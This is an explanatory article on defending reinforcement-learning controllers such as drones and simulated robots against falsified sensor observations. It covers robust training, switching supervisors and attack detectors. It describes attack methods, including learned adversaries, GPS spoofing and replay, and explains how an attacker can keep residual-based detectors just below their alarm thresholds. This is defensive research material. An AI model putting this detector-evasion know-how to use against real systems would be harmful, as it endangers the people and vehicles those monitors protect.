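# Switching between a standard and a robust control policy when observations may be attacked

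## The two policies, the supervisor and the attacker

A learned controller turns sensor readings into actions, such as braking, turning a joint or slowing a drone. Most such controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network acts in a simulator and is gradually adjusted towards behaviour that earns more reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions from readings is the controller's policy. The policy depends on accurate readings, so anyone who can falsify them can cause a crash without touching the machine or its software.

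One remedy is a robust policy, which is trained or designed to lose little performance when the readings are false. But it often performs worse than a standard policy when there is no attack. Some researchers therefore keep both and add a supervisor, a component that estimates during operation whether an attack is under way and selects which policy acts. The fallback is what the supervisor switches to under attack. It can be a robust policy, a simple controller that engineers have verified, or a controlled stop.

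### A drone with a false position

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated parcel-delivery traffic of about 65 small drones per run, on routes that cross and merge. Once a second, each drone slows down, holds its speed or accelerates, based on its own satellite-navigation position and those its neighbours broadcast. Two drones within 100 metres of each other count as a near mid-air collision. The standard policy was trained on true positions. The simulated attacker shifts the reported positions by up to 60 metres on each axis, always in the direction that hides danger, so that two drones on a collision course appear well apart.

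Zongo and Wei compared this policy with a cautious version that required no retraining. In the cautious version, a filter moves each pair of drones closer together in the data, towards the worst positions possible given the error, and the same policy acts on the filtered data. The near mid-air collisions per run were as follows.

| Share of the full error applied | Standard policy | Cautious version |
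|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Neither column is satisfactory in every row. The top row is the weaker evidence, because with 100 runs per setting it compares about two events with eight. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because an even more pessimistic filter setting also did worse than the standard policy on true positions. Caution probably also makes flights longer, but Zongo and Wei did not measure this.

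Suppose that one run in ten is under full attack. On these figures, the standard policy alone would average 0.085 near-collisions per run and the cautious version 0.08. A supervisor that always picked the right one would average 0.026. A real supervisor would gain less, and how much less depends on its mistakes and delays.

The gap also depends on the robust policy having a price, and that varies. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, trained a separate robust policy for similar traffic and found it about as safe as the standard one on true positions. When the attacker corrupted 95 per cent of observations, the standard policy had roughly 18 near-collisions per run and the robust one roughly 5. If those results hold up, an operator should simply fly the robust policy all the time. (Five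 near-collisions per run is still a bad day, so "robust" should not be read as "safe".)

### States, observations and the attacker's move

The state s is the true condition of the world at one moment. In the drone case, it is where every aircraft is and how fast it is flying. The observation is the information the controller receives about that state. The controller responds with an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the step produces a reward, a number that scores how well it went. Zongo and colleagues compute the reward from true positions, because collisions depend on where the aircraft actually are, whatever the instruments show. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less than earlier ones.

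When the observation equals the state, this is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At every step the attacker sees the true state s and picks a false one, ν(s), from a set B(s) of permitted falsifications. The policy acts on ν(s). The world then moves on from s, which the attacker never touched. The value of a state, meaning the return that the controller can expect from there on, is

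V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here π(a | ν(s)) is the probability that the policy chooses action a when it observes ν(s), and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The two sums average over the possible actions and next states.

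The attacker's function ν appears directly only inside the policy, so an attack does damage only by causing bad actions. In the older "robust Markov decision process", the worst case instead alters the physics, such as a robot's mass or the friction under its feet. Setting ν(s) = s gives the clean return, and any other ν gives the attacked return for that attack. Most studies let B(s) contain every observation within a fixed distance ε of the truth, called the attack budget. This limit applies to each step separately, so an attacker can alter hundreds of observations in a run by up to ε each.

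Zhang and colleagues proved that every fixed policy has a worst attacker, whose effect can in principle be calculated. In their three-state example, the policy that is best on true observations earns no reward once the attacker mixes up the states, while a policy that acts at random still earns some because false readings can't change what it does. They also proved that sometimes no policy is best in every state against its own worst attacker, so the designer has to give up value in some states to protect others.

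A further theorem shows that the loss in value is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted falsification can cause. With γ at 0.99, the constant is nearly 20,000 times the largest single-step reward. The value can never fall by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when the action probabilities change by less than about one percentage point. It is useful as a guide to training, because an attacker can do little damage to a policy that acts almost the same on every observation in B(s).

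### What the attacks achieve

Six kinds of attack recur in the studies of switching.

- Random noise jitters the readings without any plan, and usually does the least harm.
- A gradient-based perturbation, most often projected gradient descent (PGD), exploits knowledge of the policy's network to make a small change that pushes it towards a bad action at that moment.
- SA-RL, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, is an attacker that itself learns by reinforcement, earning whatever the controller loses, and can therefore lead the controller into trouble over many steps.
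- PA-AD, from Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, has the same aim but learns which actions to provoke, a smaller problem that stays manageable when the observation is a camera image.
- Replay substitutes an old, genuine recording for the live feed, so that the controller reacts to a scene that is over.
- Position spoofing makes a satellite-navigation receiver report a place where the vehicle is not.

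An attacker that plans ahead can do much more damage. On two simulated running robots, an earlier strong attack cut the controller's reward to less than a tenth of normal, and the robots more or less stood still. SA-RL, which plans ahead, made them run the wrong way and collect a large negative reward. A return measured under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used, and a policy that withstands PGD may still fail against an attacker that plans.

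Agents that don't use neural networks can also be vulnerable. The same 2021 work includes a small grid world in which the agent's policy is an exact table. The attacker can only make the agent believe it is one cell away from its true position, yet this repeatedly sends the agent into a trap.

Replay and spoofing fit the formal model less well than the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker's falsification depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time. A replayed frame depends on when it was recorded, and it can differ from the live scene by far more than any small ε. A patient spoofer starts by reporting the true position, then shifts the report slowly enough that the motion stays plausible. Zongo and colleagues say their model leaves this case out, and expect their robust policy's lead to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

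A policy that is robust to one kind of attack can also fail against another, so the fallback has to suit the attack. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, gave drones a constant position error and counted how many reached their destination within 500 steps. The best of the existing robust policies succeeded in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, which was worse than the standard policy. Their new policy succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent. A supervisor that correctly recognised the spoofing and switched to one of the older robust policies would therefore have lowered the success rate.

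### The Simplex architecture

The idea of backing up a high-performance controller with a dependable one comes from the Simplex architecture, which Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, traces to Seto and colleagues and to Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and upgrade control software while the system was running, not to defend against attackers. The engineers combined an unverified high-performance controller, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that chose between the two. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) allows the unverified controller to be a human pilot. Its example of a trusted controller is the preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying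 into the ground.

The monitor needs a rule for when to switch to the trusted controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) starts from the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on, given the system's inertia. Because the state could leave this set between two checks, a common technique shrinks the set by the furthest the state can travel in that time. For two drones flying at each other at 20 metres per second each, with one check per second, that margin is 40 metres. The high-performance controller stays in charge while the state is inside the smaller set, called the trigger set. In the traditional design, the trusted controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the high-performance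 controller.

A Simplex designer assumes that the controller may fail and that the sensors are reliable. An observation attack creates the opposite problem, because the standard policy is sound and the readings are false. The supervisor may also be using those readings. In the drone system of *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers receive the same sensor data. This is reasonable against a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a computer without changing the measurements, but it does not protect against a false position. If an attack can shift the reported position of each of two drones by 60 metres, drones that are 90 metres apart can appear to be 210 metres apart, and a monitor set to act below 100 metres will not do so. The earlier versions of the Simplex guarantee that Al-Eryani knows of do not cover this case,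 because they all assume that the monitor reads the true state or an estimate whose errors are random.

An experiment in *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an ordinary switching design can fare badly under attack. It tested several controllers on a simulated quadcopter under position spoofing. A standard learned policy crashed every time. A hybrid that switched between a learned policy and a conventional stabilising controller, depending on whether the aircraft was in an unsafe zone, crashed in half of its runs. A single policy with adversarial training never crashed and completed 82 per cent of its missions. The experiment does not show how much the switching rule and the fallback controller each contributed to the hybrid's crashes. Still, a switching rule based on the aircraft's position has an obvious weakness when the attacker controls the reported position.

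### Switching within a run and between runs

The studies use "switching" in two senses. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) formulate it as a choice among one standard and several robust drone policies at every time step, so the policy can change mid-flight. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) choose a policy at the start of each run, based on rewards from earlier runs, and keep it until the run ends.

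Switching policies between runs is much easier than switching during a run. It needs only a score for each finished run, not an attack detector, and it can adapt to an attacker who is weak or often absent. Liu and colleagues think such attackers are common in practice, because an attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors. The drawback is that the policy can't change if an attack begins halfway through a run. That may be tolerable for a parcel-sorting robot that occasionally drops a parcel, but it is a poor plan for a drone over a city, because the drone may not survive a failed run.

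Switching during a run can save that run, but the supervisor has to decide from a few readings, some of which may be false. Also, a robust policy that does well when it flies from take-off may do much worse when it takes over after twenty seconds of misdirected flight, close to another aircraft and closing fast. Its attacked return is measured over whole runs, so it does not show how well the policy would perform after such a switch.

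## Training the robust policy and measuring what it costs

The most direct way to make a policy robust is to attack it during training. Early attempts replaced some training observations with ones from a gradient-based attack, with poor results. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2020 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Their standard policy had a clean return of about 3,170. A policy trained with attacks on half of its steps reached only 174, one trained with attacks on every step reached 6, and both did even worse when attacked. Better methods followed between 2020 and 2024. Newer work outperforms most of them but reuses their components.

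### Penalising changes of action

The 2020 remedy builds on the theorem that ties the loss in value to changes of action. Training adds a penalty for acting differently on a false observation than on the true one. For a policy that outputs an average action μ(s) plus random noise with covariance C, the penalty is

½ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of [μ(ŝ) − μ(s)]ᵀ C⁻¹ [μ(ŝ) − μ(s)]

For each state the robot visited, the algorithm searches for the false observation ŝ that changes the average action most. It squares that change, scales it by the noise and adds up the results. It then adjusts the network to increase the reward and reduce this sum, which acts as a penalty with weight κ.

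Finding ŝ is the hard part because the penalty's gradient is zero at the true observation, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. One solution is to add random noise to the search. The other is to compute an upper bound on how much the network's output can change within B(s), and reduce that bound instead.

In their 2021 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues found that Hopper's clean return was about 1,440 with the largest weight κ they tried and about 3,700 with a better one. Designers usually choose κ by training policies with many different values and comparing them.

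*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) replaces this search with a weight that adjusts automatically. The method maximises the clean return subject to a floor on the attacked return. The weight rises while the attacked return is below the floor and falls once it is above. In one version the floor is the previous policy's attacked return, so robustness should not get worse from one update to the next. Calculating the true worst case at every update would be too slow, so the algorithm uses upper bounds on the loss.

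Andam and colleagues also corrected the constant in the 2020 theorem, but the correction raises it by only 1 per cent when γ is 0.99. Their bounds are more useful for explaining why two later penalties, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, work better when combined with the 2020 penalty. The bound for each includes the change in action probabilities as a term.

Training on attacked observations has also returned, now combined with other techniques. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) describes a method that attacks a fraction of each training batch and adds the 2020 penalty and a second smoothness term. The method keeps the intermediate version of the policy that scores best on attacked test runs. This is a sensible way to choose a fallback policy, since the version with the best clean return may be fragile.

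### Training against a learned attacker

A smooth network can still follow a strategy that leaves no room for error. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from the 2021 work, goes after the strategy itself. It repeats two steps:

1. Freeze the attacker, run the policy on falsified observations, and update the policy to earn more.
2. Freeze the policy, run the attacker against it, and update the attacker to make the policy earn less.

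While the attacker is frozen, a single observation no longer identifies the state, but a sequence of observations may, so memory helps the policy. In the small grid world where an attacker kept sending an agent into a trap, Zhang and colleagues used a planning program to compute a policy with eight internal memory states. That policy earned close to the full reward under the same attack.

For the simulated robots, the robust policy used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the standard policy had a return of 5,687 without an attack and −872 under attack. Adding memory alone raised the attacked return only to −513, and combining memory with ATLA, which trains the policy against a learned attacker, raised it to 716. Adding the action penalty as well raised it to 3,765, with a return of 5,359 without an attack, so the penalty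 evidently fixes different weaknesses than training against a learned attacker does.

ATLA's main drawback is the amount of simulation it needs, because the attacker has to practise too. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, found a way to avoid the attacker's practice runs. Their method, VALT, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a training algorithm that learns from a store of past experience and keeps an estimate of the return that each action will bring. The attacker's aim is the exact opposite of the policy's, so the same estimate with its sign reversed shows the attacker what to do. In the version called VALT-SOFT, the attacker picks a false observation ŝ with probability

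ν(ŝ | s) ∝ p(ŝ | s) · exp(−V(s, ŝ) / α)

Here V(s, ŝ) is the estimated value of being in state s while the policy acts on ŝ, and p is the uniform distribution over the permitted observations. As α increases, the attack concentrates less on the most harmful observations and becomes closer to random noise.

On Ant, VALT needed 3 million simulation steps, while ATLA needed 20 million. When attacks falsified every observation in Ant's practice runs, VALT-SOFT became so pessimistic that training broke down. An even mix of true and false observations generally worked better.

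### Limiting how sharply the policy can respond

A penalty discourages sharp responses, whereas a Lipschitz network cannot produce them. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of inputs. With L equal to 1, the output never changes by more than the input did.

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) presents SortRL, which builds such a network for tasks with a short list of possible actions. Each unit shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them and adds them up with weights that total no more than 1, so it can't magnify a change in its inputs. The network scores every action, and the policy takes the one with the highest score. A false observation within budget ε can lower the highest score by at most ε and raise the second-highest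 by at most ε, so if the gap between them exceeds 2ε, no permitted attack can change the action.

SortRL first trains a standard policy, then trains the Lipschitz network to copy that policy's decisions while widening the gaps between its scores for different actions. In the video game RoadRunner, an attack that changed each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range reduced a standard policy's game score from 43,390 to zero. SortRL scored 43,697 without an attack and 40,905 under an attack five times as large.

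The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to motors, which take continuous commands. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) describes the usual substitute, a penalty on how steeply action probabilities change with the observation. Robotics researchers have mostly used it to stop humanoid robots from shaking, rather than to defend against attacks. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that a single limit L can't suit every region of the input space and may rule out the best policy. A drone, for example, may need to react sharply near another aircraft and hardly at all in open sky.

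### Training against disturbed actions

A policy that can recover from wrong actions should also tolerate some of the false observations that cause them. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train for wrong actions directly. Next to the usual estimate of return, their algorithm learns a pessimistic one, which assumes that an attacker will add the worst disturbance δ, up to a fixed size, to every later action:

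Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ min over δ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

Training adjusts the policy to improve a weighted mixture of the two estimates. When the updates from the two estimates conflict, the version for deterministic policies removes from each update the part that works against the other.

This also raised the clean return. On Ant, the clean return rose from 5,548 to 6,228, and the return under the strongest attack on actions rose from 719 to 2,853. An older method that trained the policy alongside an attacker reached a clean return of only 705.

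These tests disturbed the actions and left the observations alone, so they are indirect evidence for a fallback. A false observation can change an ordinary network's action by far more than the disturbances it trained on. A Lipschitz limit would prevent this in principle. If the action can change by at most L times the change in the observation, an attack with budget ε changes the action by at most L·ε, and training could cover disturbances of that size. Nie and colleagues did not test this combination.

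### Fallbacks that need no training

Engineers can also write the fallback by hand. A verified simple controller follows a rule simple enough for them to prove that it keeps the system safe from every state in the recoverable set. But the proof has to allow for false measurements. Suppose a vehicle needs 10 metres to stop and brakes when the measured distance to an obstacle falls to 10 metres. An attacker who can add 15 metres to the measurement will cause a crash. The engineers can make the vehicle brake at a measured distance of 25 metres, which makes it slow and cautious, or they can give the controller a sensor that the attacker can't reach.

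A controlled stop that ignores the suspect sensor avoids the problem. In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) proved that falsifying observations cannot reduce the return of a policy that takes the same action whatever it observes. They call such a policy maximally robust, but its return may be very low even without an attack.

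In practice, the fallback only needs to ignore the suspect sensors. For example, a robot arm can brake using its joint sensors and ignore its camera. This works where standing still is safe, as it is for many arms and some ground vehicles. A drone has to land, so it still needs a trustworthy measurement of height or speed.

### Four returns for four robots

Whether a learned fallback is worth switching to depends on the clean and attacked returns of both policies. Nakanishi and colleagues measured these returns on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Ant has four, and Walker2d and HalfCheetah are two-legged robots that move in a plane. The table compares standard SAC with VALT-SOFT. The attack budget differs between robots but is the same for both policies on each robot. "Attacked" is the lowest of the average returns under eight attacks, including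 SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Robot (ε) | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Robust, clean | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,199 | 2,979 | 3,228 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 5,866 | 337 | 5,604 | 4,981 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 10,985 | −51 | 5,881 | 3,584 |
| Ant (0.15) | 6,583 | −1,953 | 6,719 | 2,757 |

There is a good case for a supervisor only in HalfCheetah. The robust policy's return there is nearly 50% lower than the standard policy's when observations are clean, but more than 3,600 higher under attack.

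On Ant, the robust policy is at least as good as the standard policy without an attack and far better with one, so an operator should use it all the time. Its small advantage without an attack is not meaningful, because the standard policy's return varied by about 1,850 between runs. On Hopper, neither policy loses much, so a supervisor could recover little by switching policies.

On Walker2d, the sensible choice is again a single robust policy with no switch. VALT-SOFT loses about 4 per cent of the standard policy's clean return, but Nakanishi and colleagues also trained SAC with the 2020 action penalty. That policy had a clean return of 5,840, within half a per cent of the standard policy's, and an attacked return of 5,180, which is higher than VALT-SOFT's.

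The gap on HalfCheetah depends on how the standard policy was trained. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older and very common training algorithm, the same study measured a clean return of 5,917 for the standard policy and 5,613 for the robust one, which is only 5 per cent lower. The standard policy trained with SAC is much faster but more fragile. Random noise of the same size as the attack cut its return from 10,985 to 6,411, while the robust policy's return was still about 5,800. Most of the advantage that a supervisor would protect on HalfCheetah therefore exists only when the sensors are quite accurate.

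These figures come from twenty runs of one trained policy per method, the median of several. They are good enough to show large gaps between methods, but small gaps could easily be due to chance.

### Why robustness can cost clean return

The task itself can account for part of the performance that a robust policy loses when there is no attack. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short bridge is better when vision is clear. A policy that has to allow for fog will take the longer one, so it arrives later on a clear day. No training method can remove this delay if the policy can't tell whether there is fog.

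Another part of the lost performance comes from constraining the policy too broadly. A heavy penalty or a strict Lipschitz limit can prevent sharp reactions that the task needs, even in states where an attack would do no harm.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which no falsification permitted to the attacker changes the best action. One policy is then best both with and without an attacker, so in principle robustness need not reduce the clean return. Yet in the paper's experiments, training policies to maximise their return against the strongest attacker reduced their clean return by 32 per cent on Hopper, 56 per cent on Walker2d, 72 per cent on HalfCheetah and 68 per cent on Ant.

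Training improves a policy by small steps and stops when no small step helps. The BARPO paper argues that the strongest attacker creates many such stopping points at low returns. BARPO adjusts the attacker's strength during training so that the policy can get past them, and it consistently did better than training against the strongest attacker throughout.

The comparison with Nakanishi and colleagues supports this account, at least for Ant. With the same attack budget, one team's robust policy lost two thirds of its clean return and the other's lost none. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different training algorithms, but a loss that large can't be a fixed property of the robot. The assumption that robustness need not, in principle, reduce clean return is harder to accept for large attacks, because moving a drone's reported position by 60 metres can change whether it should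 slow down.

Robust training sometimes raises the clean return. In the 2020 experiments, the action penalty raised a humanoid robot's return from about 5,270 to 6,620. Nie, Ji and colleagues saw similar gains in some video games and suggest that most tasks reward smooth behaviour, which standard networks often fail to learn. Some of these gains are less impressive because the standard policy was weak. On Walker2d, the 2020 penalty raised one algorithm's clean return from 1,870 to 4,540, still well below the 5,866 that standard SAC later reached.

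### Capping the cost

A designer who wants a single policy can decide in advance how much clean return to give up. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do this with lexicographic optimisation, which ranks goals in strict order of priority. Their algorithm first estimates the best clean return, then looks for the most robust policy whose clean return is within a set tolerance of that best. Whenever the clean return drops below this range, the algorithm puts more weight on it to bring the policy back within the tolerance.

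They tested it in small grid worlds where the agent has to reach a target without touching lava or moving obstacles. They set the tolerance to keep the clean return as close as possible to the best. The table shows the results with PPO, and "noisy" means random errors in the observations.

| Grid world | Standard, clean | Standard, noisy | Capped cost, clean | Capped cost, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
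| Lava gap | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lava crossing | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

On the lava crossing, the 2020 action penalty did worse in both conditions, scoring 0.88 with clean observations and 0.64 with noisy ones. The cap held well, but it was tested against random errors of the kind the policy had trained on. An attacker that plans ahead would be a much harder test.

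The method suits a policy that has to do the whole job alone. Clean return matters much less for a fallback, which acts without an attack only during false alarms. It makes more sense to train a fallback for the highest attacked return and leave normal operation to the standard policy. Capping the loss of clean return is an alternative to building a supervisor, and designers should try it first because it needs no detector.

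### What to measure before building a supervisor

The first step is to measure four returns, one for each policy with and without an attack. Both policies should face the same budget, with a separate attacker trained against each. A weak attack makes the standard policy look more robust than it is. On HalfCheetah, standard SAC kept a return above 3,200 under the heuristic attacks, and only a learned attacker brought it below zero. Each return should come from several training runs, because two policies trained in the same way can differ widely. If a robust policy matches the standard one's return without an attack, the project can stop at this step.

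If a gap remains, three further measurements are worth the trouble:

- The standard policy's return with the sensor noise that the machine will meet in normal service. On Ant, random noise within the attack budget cut standard SAC's return from 6,583 to 996, so a "clean" return from a perfect simulator can be badly misleading.
- The fallback's return under the attacks that the operator actually expects, such as replay or a slowly drifting position.
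- The fallback's return when it takes over partway through a run, after the standard policy has acted on false observations for one second, five seconds and so on. The same test without an attack gives the price of a false alarm.

The takeover figures should replace the whole-run returns wherever they differ, including in the break-even calculation that sets the alarm threshold. They also show how quickly the supervisor has to react. A slow, careful detector is good enough if the fallback can still recover after five seconds of misdirected control, but even a very accurate detector may be too late if the fallback can no longer recover after one second.

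## Choosing a signal that reveals falsified observations

After preparing both policies, the designer chooses a detection signal, a number that the supervisor compares with a threshold to decide whether an attack is under way. A good signal rises soon after an attack begins and stays low when there is no attack. A supervisor can watch the reward, or add a secret signal to the commands and check that it appears in the readings. Most detectors instead measure forecast errors, unusual policy behaviour, distance from normal data or disagreement between sensors.

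Studies usually report each detector's detection rate, which is the share of falsified observations that set off an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of true observations that do. A policy playing an Atari video game typically makes 15 decisions a second, so even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means a false alarm about every seven seconds. The false-alarm share α will be higher than 1 per cent if the fallback keeps control for a while after each alarm. Some studies instead report the AUC, which is the chance that a falsified observation gets a higher signal than a true one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses.

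### Errors in a forecast

Engineers were checking sensors against forecasts long before anyone trained a neural network to control a robot. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the state. It forecasts the next measurement from that estimate, the last command and a model of the physics, then corrects the estimate when the measurement arrives. The residual r is the measurement minus the forecast. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, turn it into a single number:

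z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Here Σ is the covariance of the residual in normal operation, so z is large only when the error is large compared with the usual noise. If the system is linear and its noise is normally distributed, z follows a chi-squared distribution with mean m when there is no attack, where m is the number of sensor readings. The chi-square test raises an alarm whenever z exceeds a threshold. Under these assumptions, a threshold of 9.2 for two readings gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of steps.

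The chi-square test judges each measurement alone, so a small falsification can continue indefinitely without an alarm. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up the evidence over time:

s becomes max(0, s + r − b)

In this formula, s is a running sum and r is a measure of the residual's size, such as z. The bias b is slightly above the normal average of r. When s exceeds a threshold, the test raises an alarm and resets s to zero. If b is too low, s climbs even in normal operation, so false alarms are inevitable.

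Suppose that r averages 0.8 in normal operation, b is 1.2 and the alarm threshold is 5. Normally the sum s loses 0.4 a step on average and stays near zero. An attack that raises the average of r to 2.0 adds 0.8 a step, so s is 4.8 after six steps and triggers the alarm at the seventh, when it reaches 5.6. If a weaker attack raises the average to 1.1, s still loses 0.1 a step, so the attack rarely triggers the alarm.

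How often the test raises an alarm depends on the noise. If r has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its errors are normally distributed and independent, a standard approximation gives about one alarm per 1,000 steps under the weak attack and one in tens of millions of steps without an attack. A test that checks one reading at a time would need a threshold of about 3.5 to have so few false alarms, and would then typically take hundreds of steps to detect even the stronger attack. Real sensor errors rarely meet these assumptions, so a designer should measure the false-alarm rate on recorded data.

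An attacker who knows the settings can keep the signal just below the threshold. Against the one-reading test, the attacker can hold r at 3.5 forever. Against CUSUM, the attacker can use up the allowance of 5 once and must then keep r at 1.2 or below. Murguia and Ruths compare detectors by calculating how far such "zero-alarm" attacks can push a system.

*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) describes a chi-square test over a window of recent measurements, which uses some history but is easier to analyse than CUSUM. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test of whether the signs of the residuals look random. This test may reveal a steady false shift that is too small for CUSUM to detect but still pushes most residuals to the same side of zero.

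All of these tests can miss slow attacks, because the filter corrects its estimate with every measurement, including the false ones. After a sudden 60-metre shift in a drone's reported position, the residual may be large for only a few steps before the estimate moves to the false position. A shift that grows slowly may never produce a large residual.

A Kalman filter also needs a mathematical model of what the sensor will show, which is impractical for a camera. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a neural network to predict the next video frame from recent frames and actions. Their method then gives the policy both the predicted and the observed frame, and measures how much its action probabilities differ:

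D = Σₐ | π(a | predicted frame) − π(a | observed frame) |

A large D means that the observed frame pushes the policy towards an action that the recent past does not support. This comparison ignores prediction errors that do not affect the action, such as a slightly blurred background.

Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million frames from each of five Atari games. They then attacked half of the time steps, chosen at random, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 per cent of the brightness range. Visual foresight did better than three detectors designed for single images, and D stayed high throughout attacks lasting 200 frames. Detection was much worse when the predictor was less accurate, so the method suits games and controlled indoor robotics better than open streets. The attacker in these tests knew the policy but did not know about the detector.

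*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) retested visual foresight and found that it protected poorly against attacks that reuse a fixed pattern. In the tests on the game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the policy acted on the predicted frame after an alarm. The score stayed at 21 under a standard gradient attack, which computes a new change for every frame. Under four fixed-pattern attacks, it fell to about 0 in two cases and to about −20 or −21 in the others. This may be because the earlier frames also contain the pattern, and the predictor copies it into the forecast. In Freeway, another game, visual foresight lowered the score from 34 to 32 even without an attack.

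Robotics researchers have recently returned to forecasts of this kind. *ReAP* (2026) cites two monitors for robot arms, Foresight and ContactGuard, that use networks trained to predict the results of the robot's actions. Both are designed to detect failures in handling objects, not attacks.

### Odd behaviour in the policy

An attacker who searches for a harmful observation tends to leave traces in the policy's own network. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look for them in the curvature of the policy's loss. Let a* be the action that the policy prefers on observation o. The loss J(o) = −log π(a* | o) is low when the policy strongly prefers that action. The detector takes a small step η in a direction that increases J, keeps a* fixed, and compares the new loss with a straight-line prediction:

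L = J(o + η) − [ J(o) + ∇J(o) · η ]

L measures how the loss curves in that direction. It is usually negative on true observations, meaning that the loss bends below the straight line, and higher on attacked ones. This is because the attacker searches for a nearby observation where the policy strongly prefers the wrong action, and stops when no small change helps. If the loss still curved sharply downwards at that point, the attacker could have gone further. True observations don't come from such a search, so the loss can still curve sharply downwards there.

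The supervisor records the mean and standard deviation of L in normal operation and raises an alarm when L is too many standard deviations from the mean. This test needs only one gradient calculation and two policy evaluations per observation. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tried it in seven Atari games with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It detected more than 99 per cent of observations falsified by a one-step gradient attack. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, it detected between 71 and 99 per cent, depending on the game.

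They also built an attacker who tries to keep L low. When the attack could lose at most a tenth of its effect on the policy, detection fell to 38 per cent in the worst game and 85 per cent in the best. Even 38 per cent is useful in a long attack, because if misses were independent, the attacker would have only a 9 per cent chance of getting five false observations in a row past the detector. A bigger concern is that curvature reveals only attacks that exploit the network. L should not be unusual for a replayed frame, which is a genuine observation, or for a plausible false position.

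AD³, the detector proposed in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ignores the observations and watches the actions. It works as follows:

1. During 12 attack-free runs, record how often each action follows each other action.
2. During 24 more attack-free runs, measure how far each run's pattern differs from the recorded one, and set the threshold from those differences.
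3. In service, keep updating the current run's pattern and raise an alarm when it has differed too much over a window of time.

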